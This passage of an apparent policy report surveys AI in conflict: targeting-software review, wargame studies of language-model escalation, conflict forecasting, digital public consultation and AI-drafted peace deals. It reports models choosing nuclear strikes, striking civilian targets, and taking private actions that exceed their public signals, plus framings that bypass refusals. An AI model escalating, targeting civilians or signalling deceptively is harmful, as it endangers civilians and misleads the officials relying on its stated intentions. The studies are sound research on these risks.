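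The new function could also make automation bias worse. Before the strike, staff who expected Maven to catch outdated records may have had no good reason to. Now they have one, and they may look less carefully for the errors that the function misses. CENTCOM could limit this by planting outdated records in exercises and telling reviewers how many the software finds. It could also have the software block any flagged target until a named officer records current evidence that the site is military.

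## What language models advise in simulated crises

At Minab, commanders had already decided to attack the Guard's navy, and staff were wrong about which buildings belonged to it. Language models may also influence the earlier decisions about whether to use force and how much. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's Thunderforge project, awarded in March 2025 to a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, aims to have language models draft operations plans and test them in simulated wargames. A model used this way could do harm even if all its facts were correct, by making a threat or a strike look like the sensible next step.

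### How researchers test the advice

In a simulation, language models play the governments in an invented crisis, and each turn's choices affect the next. Simulations can reveal how a model behaves when it is losing or when an opponent breaks a promise, but researchers usually run only tens of games. In a questionnaire, a model reads about one situation and picks a course of action from a short list. Questionnaires are easy to repeat, so researchers can change one detail, such as the country the model is advising, and see whether the answer changes.

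The early studies found that models tended to escalate. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models play out 14-day crises among eight invented nations. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that every model in that study escalated at first, none calmed the crisis later, and jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the US and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. A 2025 CSIS benchmark tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. The models differed widely and were most aggressive when advising the United States or Britain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found escalation again in 2025 with 12 newer models.

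### A nuclear crisis played 21 times

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and the fear of a first strike.

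On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, which they saw as descriptions without numbers:

- eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender
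- a return to the starting positions
- 11 kinds of diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure
- ten nuclear steps, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given step. It counts both sides of the games that models played against themselves, so each percentage is out of 14.

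| Step reached, or a higher one | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or a higher one. This figure may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons, because two of the levels above a limited strike are only threats. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the 95 percent figure for threats, but Payne counted at least one nuclear signal in every game.

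The bottom row of the table is also misleading. Payne's simulation included accidents, which raised 5 to 15 percent of nuclear-level moves by one to three steps. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents that occurred after it had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that both games ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 could not react. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

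GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. It reached the level of a limited strike in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne attributes the change to time pressure, but concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. The scenarios with deadlines often had more alarming text too, such as a warning in one that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and a statement in another that "all options must be considered". Whatever caused the change, a buyer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the calmer scenarios would have badly misjudged how likely it was to escalate.

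Across about 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action they took was returning to starting positions, which they did 45 times. When they de-escalated, they reduced the violence without giving anything up. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

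The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. The side that took the more forceful step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. A side that offered a ceasefire therefore lost territory unless its opponent de-escalated as much on the same turn. Several scenario descriptions also included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or invite new challengers. A model playing to win had little reason to concede, so the result is weak evidence of whether it would advise a real government to accept a ceasefire that both sides wanted.

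The models' threats were often ineffective. Opponents stepped down after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level moves. Public signals were also unreliable. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but most of its more forceful moves went beyond what it had announced. If a model drafted both a government's statements and its plans, an opponent that noticed this pattern might stop believing the government's reassurances.

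### Asking the same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave language models a questionnaire that named real countries. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Changing the country and adding sentences to some scenarios produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

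In the escalation scenarios, the model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models, and nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Payne's models chose nuclear use far more often, but they faced opponents that kept escalating, and they gained territory by escalating further.

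Models chose a nuclear option much more often for some countries than for others, in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states. The earlier CSIS benchmark had found models most aggressive when they advised the US or Britain, though it measured escalation more broadly. Some of the new differences may reflect the countries' real policies, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most 8 percentage points.

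A model that is cautious on one subject may not be on another. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 percent of its answers about crises, more than any other model, but it declined to cooperate in 69 percent of its answers about arms control.

The more basic problem is that the advice was unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. In 24 percent of cases, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in two out of five runs, and two officers each ask it once. The chance that one is advised to make the threat and the other is not is:

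**2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 percent**

Each officer would see a single recommendation with reasons attached, and neither would know that the model often recommends something else.

Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, which leaves considerable randomness, and also shuffled the order of the options on each run. Lowering the temperature would make the answers more repeatable, but it would hide the model's uncertainty from the officers. Asking the question many times and showing them the spread of answers would be more useful. Consistency does not guarantee caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also the most likely to choose nuclear use.

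Models' advice can also be inconsistent without multiple-choice questions. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, let five older models answer in their own words, and the recommendations varied far more than differences in phrasing could explain.

### Strikes on civilians

Drinkall tested which targets models would attack. In each of 90 simulated air wars, one model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1) played all six nations for 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions. Five of the actions were strikes on military targets, five on sites such as power stations and ports, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Llama ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth.

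These strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Each nation took three actions per turn, for a total of about 252 per simulation. A player choosing at random would have ordered about 42 strikes on civilian targets, whereas Llama averaged 3.5 and Gemini 0.9, so the models clearly avoided such targets most of the time. But the descriptions were explicit about what the targets were, and an adviser that occasionally proposes bombing a refugee camp is still dangerous if nobody checks each proposal.

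Drinkall also estimated how much civilian harm the models would accept. He gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, based on three past attacks, such as 10 for a power station and 210 for a hospital. The average for the models' strikes on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Because the numbers are fixed by type of target, the increase means that the models moved toward deadlier types as the war went on. It does not show that they would have accepted 28 deaths if given that figure. A strike on a power station may also be lawful, depending on the facts, as with the substation in the first section.

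Models do much better when the request is openly unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment with 322 requests to violate international humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the eight models refused more than 90 percent of them, and GPT-4o refused more than 98 percent. Yet GPT-4o ordered attacks on civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. A plausible reason is that nobody in the simulations asked it to break the law. It chose the unlawful action from a list of options while pursuing another goal. Armed forces therefore cannot rely on refusals to keep unlawful targets out of a plan, and need to check the plan itself as well.

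### How closely the tests resemble real advice

All these settings are artificial, and a model may behave differently if it treats the crisis as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presented a nuclear decision as a board game, partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly. But armed forces also want to use models in wargames, so behaviour in games matters even if it predicts little about a real crisis. If the simulated enemy in a staff exercise never makes concessions, officers may learn to expect the same of real opponents.

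Fixed lists of options may push models toward force. Half of Drinkall's 30 actions were military strikes, and he acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. Jensen and colleagues tested for this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers and 39 percent of other answers. For 28 of the 40 alternatives the models proposed, at least one of two experts judged that the closest listed option was the one the model had usually chosen before, so the list did not greatly distort most answers. Arms control was an exception, because all 14 answers that rejected the list proposed conditional cooperation. A benchmark that offers only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate" makes such a model appear less cooperative than it is.

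The scenarios have no agreed right answers, and Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from human experts, so the 23 percent rate for nuclear options is not an error rate. In some scenarios a threat might prevent a war, and human advisers might have recommended nuclear options as often. The results on stability are easier to interpret. If a model given the same facts recommends a nuclear threat one day and no escalation the next, either one answer is worse or the choice is so close that its answers should have noted that.

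Developers have since replaced many of the tested models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Escalation has appeared in tests of several generations of models, so it was probably not a quirk of the first ones, but the tests differed too much to show whether the tendency is growing or shrinking. A military version with its own instructions and documents could also behave differently, so its buyers would have to test it.

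People can also reject the advice, and most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any use of nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne agrees that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but says that models already influence discussions among human strategists. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation and risk.

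None of these studies measured whether the advice changed what people decided. Bad strategic advice may be harder to catch than a bad target. A reviewer who doubted the entry for the school in Minab could have looked at a recent satellite image, but no image shows whether an enemy will give in to a threat. But leaders usually have more time for strategic decisions than staff have for each name on a target list, and they have other advisers who can disagree.

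### Making models less escalatory

Simple instructions can have a large effect. Elbaum and Panter reran a version of Rivera's game with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action on a scale from –2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
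| Have the model write about balancing its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to almost 0 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Have the model write about ways to de-escalate before it acts | 2.76 | 57% |

When instructed to consider de-escalation, the model took no nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is limited to one small model, one peaceful starting scenario and ten runs of each version. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so with this instruction the model may have given up things a government would want to keep.

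Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely answers even more likely, so it reduces escalation only if violence is the unusual choice. In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack in 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the scenario and language. A lower temperature would probably have made it launch every time.

Touchent's main finding is that language can matter as much as explicit instructions. Nine models advised a country with nuclear weapons on whether to attack one without any. A launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. In one scenario the country was already certain to win, so the attack was pointless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 percent of runs in English, but never in Japanese. Touchent then told the model which language to reason in, and got these launch rates:

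| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. Telling the model to write out its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, so asking a model to think before it acts is not a safeguard in itself. Elbaum and Panter's most effective instruction was to think about de-escalation, whereas Touchent's was only to analyse, in a game the model had been told to win. In the original English runs, Claude launched in one of the 13 cases where its reasoning used moral terms, such as "civilians" or "genocide", and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This does not prove that the moral reasoning caused the restraint, because the model produced both together.

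Switching to Japanese would not be a general remedy. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. An effect that depends on translation could also easily disappear in a model's next version.

There is less evidence about how training affects escalation. In Rivera's study, GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model that had not been trained on human ratings of its answers. Payne suspects that such training also explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines, though he could not examine how OpenAI had trained it. If he is right, the training made the model less willing to use force, but this restraint failed when the model faced defeat. No public experiment appears to have trained a model specifically for restraint and then tested its advice in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that there is currently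 no way to verify that an advanced model will avoid catastrophic escalation.

### What a model would need to argue for restraint

A useful adviser would need goals beyond winning. Payne's game rewarded territory, and Touchent's prompt said the model's leaders expected victory, but neither included a count of deaths. A government that wants advice on limiting harm has to ask for estimates of deaths on both sides, the risk of retaliation, and the harm the crisis would do if it lasted another month.

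The model would also need to offer practical alternatives to force, because "no escalation" gives a leader under pressure very little guidance. It could propose a private message to the other side, a pause that ends if the enemy moves its missiles, or a request for better intelligence before a deadline. Jensen and colleagues list private signals, consultation with allies and requests for information among the options their benchmark left out.

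An advisory model would have to judge the opponent well, because restraint can fail. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other two models, and it regularly underestimated its opponents' aggression. Its game against a copy of itself lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Its caution avoided a nuclear war with the copy but invited aggression from the other models. A model that recommends restraint in every case would be wrong about some opponents, and leaders would soon ignore it.

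Developers could test for this judgement with scenarios in which experienced diplomats and officers largely agree on the right response. Some scenarios should call for restraint and others for a firm response. The model should recommend restraint in the scenarios that call for it, and keep doing so when the testers repeat the question, translate it or add a deadline. Researchers could then test whether the model changes officers' decisions by giving it to a random half of the officers in a wargame and comparing the two groups. A model that argues well for restraint would save no lives if officers made the same decisions without it.

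## Forecasting violence and consulting the public in peace processes

The crises in those simulations had already begun, whereas forecasts are meant to arrive months earlier, while there may still be time to prevent the fighting. Public consultation usually comes later, when a mediator wants to know what settlement the population would accept. Both inform the people around a negotiation, but simulators and AI mediators work on the agreement itself.

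### How VIEWS predicts deaths

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by PRIO and Uppsala University, is among the best-known public forecasting systems. Every month it predicts how many people will die in armed conflict over the next three years. Its inputs are past violence, socioeconomic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions (PRIO, 2025). VIEWS combines predictions from several machine-learning models, based on patterns that preceded past violence.

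*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes monthly forecasts at two scales, one for every country and one for squares about 55 kilometres wide across Africa and the Middle East. Nobody dies in conflict in 87 percent of the country-months or 99 percent of the square-months. A program that always predicted peace would therefore nearly always be right about a given square, but it would be useless because it would miss every outbreak of violence.

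The forecasts cover only conflicts that involve a government. The Uppsala researchers who supply the death counts record massacres of unarmed civilians and clashes between communities separately, so a region could suffer badly while its forecast stayed near zero.

VIEWS predicts where people will die more accurately than how many will die. It correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023, although copying the previous year's list would probably also have worked fairly well, because most large wars last more than a year. Mathen and Sharma (2025) report in *Re-Programming Peace* that in June 2025 VIEWS predicted 465 deaths in Ukraine for that September. PRIO's figures for 2025 average about 6,000 a month there. The VIEWS team acknowledges that its forecasts tend to be too low.

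Within a country, the forecasts can predict violence over too wide an area. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) examined the Kenya-Somalia border in the first half of 2023, where VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares reached that level. An aid agency that sent staff to all 19 would have sent most of them to the wrong place.

### Scoring a forecast

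A forecast of ten deaths could mean that about ten people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 99 percent chance of no deaths and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. A mediator would treat these cases very differently. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked 13 teams of researchers to give a probability for each possible death toll, and scored them mainly with the continuous ranked probability score:

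**Score = the sum, over every number x, of (F(x) − O(x))²**

F(x) is the forecast probability of at most x deaths. O(x) is 1 if the actual toll was at most x, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecast is a single number, its score is the distance between that number and the actual toll.

Suppose a country has a 90 percent chance of no deaths next month and a 10 percent chance of 100, and a forecaster reports exactly those odds. The forecaster scores 1 if the month is quiet (100 × 0.1²) and 81 if it is violent (100 × 0.9²), where lower is better. A forecaster who always predicts zero deaths scores 0 in a quiet month and 100 in a violent one. Over ten such months, one of them violent, the first forecaster totals 90 and the second totals 100. This is a small margin, given that only the first forecaster warned of possible violence.

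Real results show the same problem. The table gives average scores for three very simple country forecasts.

| Forecast | 2019 | 2022 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 23.0 | 121.0 | 56.8 |
| The latest month repeats itself | 9.5 | 131.0 | 158.2 |
| Any of the past 12 months could repeat itself | 9.2 | 124.0 | 49.4 |

In 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a forecast of peace everywhere scored better than either forecast based on recent violence. More sophisticated models have struggled to beat these simple rules. According to PRIO, a benchmark that reuses past observations was ahead of all the competing teams at both scales in February 2025.

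### Why new wars are the hardest to predict

Recent deaths are among the best predictors of future deaths, so a model has very little useful data for a country that has been at peace for 30 years. Such a country looks much like dozens of other peaceful countries, nearly all of which will stay peaceful. Models also have few past outbreaks to learn from, and tension can last for years before fighting starts.

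Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, looked for earlier signs of conflict in the news. Their software sorted more than four million newspaper articles by topic and used changes in those topics to estimate the risk of conflict. Coverage can change before anyone is killed, which gives this method an advantage over counting deaths. But a review of conflict models from Anticipation Hub (2022) did not find enough reason to let them trigger humanitarian action on their own, partly because they were poor at predicting new conflicts.

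### False alarms and missed wars

Anyone who uses a forecast has to decide how high the risk must be before they act. Imagine 100 peaceful countries, four of which will have a war within a year unless someone prevents it. A diplomatic mission costs $2 million and a war costs $1 billion.

| | Warn rarely | Warn often |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings, each followed by a mission | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | 4 | 27 |
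| Missed wars | 3 | 1 |
| Expected net saving if a mission prevents 1 war in 10 | $90 million | $240 million |
| Expected net saving if a mission prevents 1 war in 100 | $0 | –$30 million |

Catching two more wars is worth 27 false alarms if missions work one time in ten, but frequent warnings lose money if missions work only one time in 100. Frequent false alarms do not make a system useless, as with alerts before an air strike. WRI's *Conflict Forecast* (2024) describes a public tool whose conflict predictions are wrong half the time, which would be excellent in this example.

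The success rate of prevention matters more and is much less certain. The IMF says each dollar spent on preventing conflict in high-risk countries could save $26 to $103. But that range comes from simulations in *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), and researchers have not confirmed it by counting the wars that prevention averted.

False alarms can also cause harm that the table omits. Kjærum and Madsen (2025), in *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*, warn that families who hear a prediction may sell their belongings and flee from an attack that never comes. An armed group that sees the forecast might attack first.

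### Has a forecast ever prevented violence?

PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) says that Britain, Germany and Canada use VIEWS forecasts for internal planning, but that the VIEWS team rarely learns how because the subject is politically sensitive. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization plans to release money for food crises based partly on the forecasts, but the scheme had not started as of February 2026.

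The best candidate is a smaller project in Akobo, a county in eastern South Sudan where Lou Nuer and Murle communities have fought over cattle raids, abductions and revenge killings. The Danish Refugee Council built a model that predicts how many people will flee their homes in the next three or four months. In historical tests in Burkina Faso, using a predicted increase of 1,200 people as the threshold for action led to the right decision 69 percent of the time, with 14 percent false alarms and 17 percent misses. Raising the threshold to 10,000 increased the share of right decisions to 90 percent, probably in part because such large movements are rare and doing nothing is usually correct.

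In Akobo, a prediction that the number of displaced people would rise by 1,000 was enough to send staff to assess needs. More sensitive steps also required warning signs chosen by local peace committees, such as people feeling unsafe at the edge of town or young men disappearing from the markets. According to the Danish Refugee Council's *Anticipatory Action for conflict-induced displacement in South Sudan* (2025), the model predicted in May 2024 that 1,500 people would be displaced, and the organisation began talks between the communities.

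Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)* credits the project with reducing violence and saving up to €6.60 for every euro spent. ACLED's *Helping the Danish Refugee Council anticipate and prevent forced displacement* says the project kept 2,800 people from being displaced. ACLED supplies the model's conflict data, so it has an interest in the result. The figure is nearly twice the number of people the model predicted would flee. A sample answer in the form PRIO used for its report describes the 2,800 as a difference from neighbouring areas. If the figure comes from that comparison, it may partly reflect other differences between the areas.

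The talks may well have helped, but violence between communities often comes in waves and might have subsided anyway. Easton-Calabria (2024), in *Lessons learned*, evaluated the pilot with qualitative research, which can show how people experienced the talks but not what would have happened without them.

It is also unclear how much the software added. In the Sahel, Kjærum and Madsen tested a simple survey question about whether people felt free to move around. Low scores correctly indicated whether the following month would be among the most violent in 81 percent of 246 cases. This isn't directly comparable with the model's 69 percent, which was for displacement rather than violence. But it suggests that asking residents may work about as well as machine learning where interviewers can reach them.

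The talks could not protect Akobo from the national army, whatever else they achieved. In March 2026 the army ordered civilians and aid workers to leave the county, which was hosting about 270,000 people, according to the South Sudan Humanitarian Country Team (2026). The Norwegian Refugee Council's *South Sudan Humanitarian Situation Report* (2026) describes large-scale displacement and an estimated 112,000 people left without basic services.

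Forecasts are more reliably useful for preparing for violence that nobody can stop. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Anticipation Hub's *Partners anticipate the impacts of conflict* describes early aid worth £200,000 for around 7,000 people, including hygiene kits to prevent disease. Such aid reduces suffering even if the war continues.

The Danish Refugee Council is now extending its approach to seven countries, which would allow a better test of prevention. It will probably not have the money to start talks in every place that passes the threshold. If it chose among those places at random, it could compare the ones that had talks with the ones that did not.

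### How software finds agreement

Remesh and Pol.is are two of the platforms used for public consultation. Martin Wählisch, who used to lead innovation work in the UN's political department, says such tools combine the scale of a survey with the detail of a focus group.

Remesh is mainly a tool for live sessions. A moderator asks an open question, and participants type answers in their own words. Each person then sees a small sample of the other answers and says which ones they agree with or prefer. From these votes the software estimates how many participants would support each answer, including answers that most of them never saw. The moderator can see the results within minutes and ask a follow-up question.

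A Pol.is consultation runs for days or weeks. Participants submit short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass but cannot reply, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike and doesn't need data on their religion or party. It then searches for statements that every group tends to accept. A simple way to do this is to multiply together each group's share of support for a statement.

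Suppose 800 participants fall into group A and 200 into group B.

| Statement | Support in A | Support in B | Overall support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital should control all oil revenue" | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| "Each region should receive a fixed share" | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

A majority vote would favour the first statement, even though group B overwhelmingly rejects it. Multiplying would favour the second, which is more useful to a mediator because group B may be able to restart the war.

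The method also favors vague statements. Nearly everyone will agree that "all children should be safe", but that doesn't help negotiators decide who should command the army. A moderator has to keep asking about the disputed details, where agreement is harder to find but more useful.

### Libya, Yemen and Sudan

The UN has held digital dialogues in Libya with up to 1,000 participants per session, and has used similar methods in Yemen. Mathen and Sharma explain that the software let mediation teams compare opinions across languages, ethnic groups and genders, and reach people who could not have attended a meeting because of security problems. The Libyan sessions began during the UN-led talks of 2020, so the UN's envoy could take the results to the negotiators. It is hard to trace any clause of an agreement to the sessions. The negotiators agreed to hold national elections on 24 December 2021,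 but they never took place.

More than 6,500 people used the platforms Pol.is and Mersal to contribute to a process run by Tagadom, a coalition of Sudanese civilian political groups. The University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker* reports that they included marginalised groups and Sudanese living abroad. But neither the army nor its main enemy, the Rapid Support Forces, belonged to Tagadom. The results could inform the civilians' own position, but they could affect the fighting only if they were accepted in another negotiation. The coalition broke up in early 2025, after its members disagreed about forming a rival government.

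### Who takes part, and who listens

People without a phone, electricity or a connection can't join an online session, and in a war they are often the people in most danger. Suppose 40 percent of a country is online and 70 percent of those people support a proposed ceasefire, compared with 30 percent of everyone else. An online session will report 70 percent support, while the true figure is 46 percent:

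**(0.4 × 70) + (0.6 × 30) = 46 percent**

Raising the number of participants from 1,000 to 100,000 would not correct this. Telephone interviews and visits to camps would help, although they are slower and sometimes dangerous. Organisers can at least report who took part, so that nobody presents the result as the will of the nation.

Software that handles standard Arabic well may misread a local dialect in subtle ways. It may group "disarm the militias" with "bring the militias into the army", which a militia commander would consider opposite demands. According to the University of Birmingham, Fadi Zaraket of the Doha Institute built language models for Yemen that detected nuances generic tools had missed.

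Taking part can also be dangerous. Someone's age, town and ethnic group may be enough to identify them without a name, and an armed group that obtained the records would learn who opposes it. Organisers need some of these details to check whether the session was representative, but describing participants accurately makes them harder to protect. Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), which draws on discussions with mediators and technology companies, lists confidentiality among the field's unsolved problems. Collecting only broad categories and deleting individual answers after the analysis would reduce the risk.

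The most serious limit is political. Mathen and Sharma cite research finding that resistance to including more people in peace processes comes mainly from political elites. They also argue that wider participation makes a settlement more durable only when people's input is tied to actual decisions. In Myanmar, formally including women and civil society groups backfired because they had no real influence. A digital dialogue could backfire on a larger scale by letting leaders claim public support for terms they had already chosen.

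Leaders sometimes have good reasons to depart from public opinion. An amnesty for commanders may be deeply unpopular and still be the only way to get them to stop fighting. Before the consultation starts, a mediator could ask the parties to agree to answer in writing the main proposals that come out of it. They could still reject a proposal, but they would have to tell the public why.

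## Using AI to draft, simulate and mediate agreements

Public consultation can show a mediator which terms people might accept, but someone still has to write the terms and get the armed parties to agree to them. Researchers and negotiators have tried using language models to estimate how each party would react to a deal, draft the text, and mediate between the parties.

### A simulator for the war in Ukraine

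The *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* is a web page where anyone can assemble a peace deal from 20 possible terms. They include Ukraine giving up its ambition to join NATO, limits on its army, relief from Western sanctions, and trials for Russian war crimes. As the user adds terms, a chart shows how satisfied Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe would be and how willing each would be to bargain. A red line marks the level of satisfaction below which a party would probably abandon the talks. If a draft falls below it, the user can press a button to highlight terms that might rescue the deal.

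The numbers come mainly from a survey. According to CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*, staff at the center's Futures Lab used AI to find the 20 terms in peace proposals published since January 2024. Policy specialists and people close to the negotiations then gave each term two scores from 0 to 10, one for how well it met a party's interests and one for how flexible the party would be about it. The lab based the red line on what each party could expect without an agreement.

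Past agreements seem to matter less to the scores than some descriptions suggest. IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025), a summary of an article in The Economist, mentions a database of 374 peace agreements. The lab's own report on a related experiment, CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, gives 333. But CSIS reports that the satisfaction scores come from the experts. A good score therefore means that the experts think Moscow would accept the deal, and doesn't measure whether similar deals have lasted.

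These judgements are probably weakest for Russia. Stefan Heumann, a German technology policy researcher quoted in Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, warns that AI cannot make up for poor information about closed societies. The lab adjusts the scores for differences between experts, but no adjustment can remove an error that all the experts share.

An overall score can also hide a term that would ruin the deal. Suppose Ukraine's satisfaction with five terms is 9, 9, 8, 8 and 0. The average of 6.8 looks acceptable, but the zero might be for recognising Russia's annexations, a concession that could bring down any Ukrainian government that signed. Users need to check the reaction to each term, which the simulator also shows.

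The lab has put the same questions to GPT-4o-mini, which played the national leaders and answered each question 1,000 times. According to CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?*, the model's answers matched the experts' view that NATO membership was out of reach for now and that Ukraine could not formally recognise Russia's conquests. The model rated Russia as much less likely to tolerate Ukraine's rearmament than the experts did. Averaging 1,000 answers removes random variation but not any bias in the news articles the model relied on. The experts presumably read much of the same news, so the match between their views and the model's answers is weak confirmation.

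In November 2025 the lab applied both sets of scores to a 28-point US peace plan. CSIS's *Will Trump’s Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* reports that the experts and the model both predicted the plan would fail over limits on Ukraine's army and the recognition of Russian territorial gains. Ten months later, territory and Ukraine's future security were still central obstacles, according to Taylor's *Russia–Ukraine Peace & Stability* (2026), which presents a negotiation game that uses GPT. That fits the prediction, but most people who had followed the war could have made it without a simulator. A harder test would cover many negotiations and record the scores before the parties responded.

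### Drafting for one side or for both

The Futures Lab has also had a language model write whole agreements. The researchers used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and the model writes its answer from them. The documents were the 333 agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks on Ukraine. The researchers asked the model about peace agreements in general, then about Ukraine and the likely obstacles, and then for three drafts of increasing ambition.

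The drafts covered the expected subjects but were politically unrealistic. Even the least ambitious required Russian forces to withdraw from Ukraine, while offering Ukraine no security guarantees. The most ambitious included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia. When the researchers asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests, the model made Ukraine non-aligned but free to join NATO later, and the lab could not see how the two terms were compatible. The source material may partly explain these problems, since most peace agreements of that period dealt with civil wars, in which former enemies have to share a state and often an army.

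Negotiators have noticed that they can steer a draft this way. On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, one of Vladimir Putin's envoys to the United States, told a Russian AI conference that AI "certainly helps prepare for negotiations". According to TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*, he said a negotiator can ask AI for a possible diplomatic agreement, then ask how it could better reflect Russia's position and argue more strongly for its concerns. UNN's *Putin’s representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026) says he is using AI on a deal with Ukraine. But the quoted remarks are about agreements in general, and the Romanian news site Gândul points out that he did not say whether he had used AI in the talks with Washington.

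Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, with or without AI. Gândul cites a Reuters report that Russians wrote the document behind the 28-point plan and passed it to US officials. Ukrainian and European leaders then had to argue against terms that favoured Moscow.

A tool that serves one side looks for a different agreement from one that serves both. The table gives invented scores for three drafts. Each score compares a draft with continuing the war, so a party would rather keep fighting than accept a draft that scores below zero for it.

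| Draft | Gain for Russia | Gain for Ukraine | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
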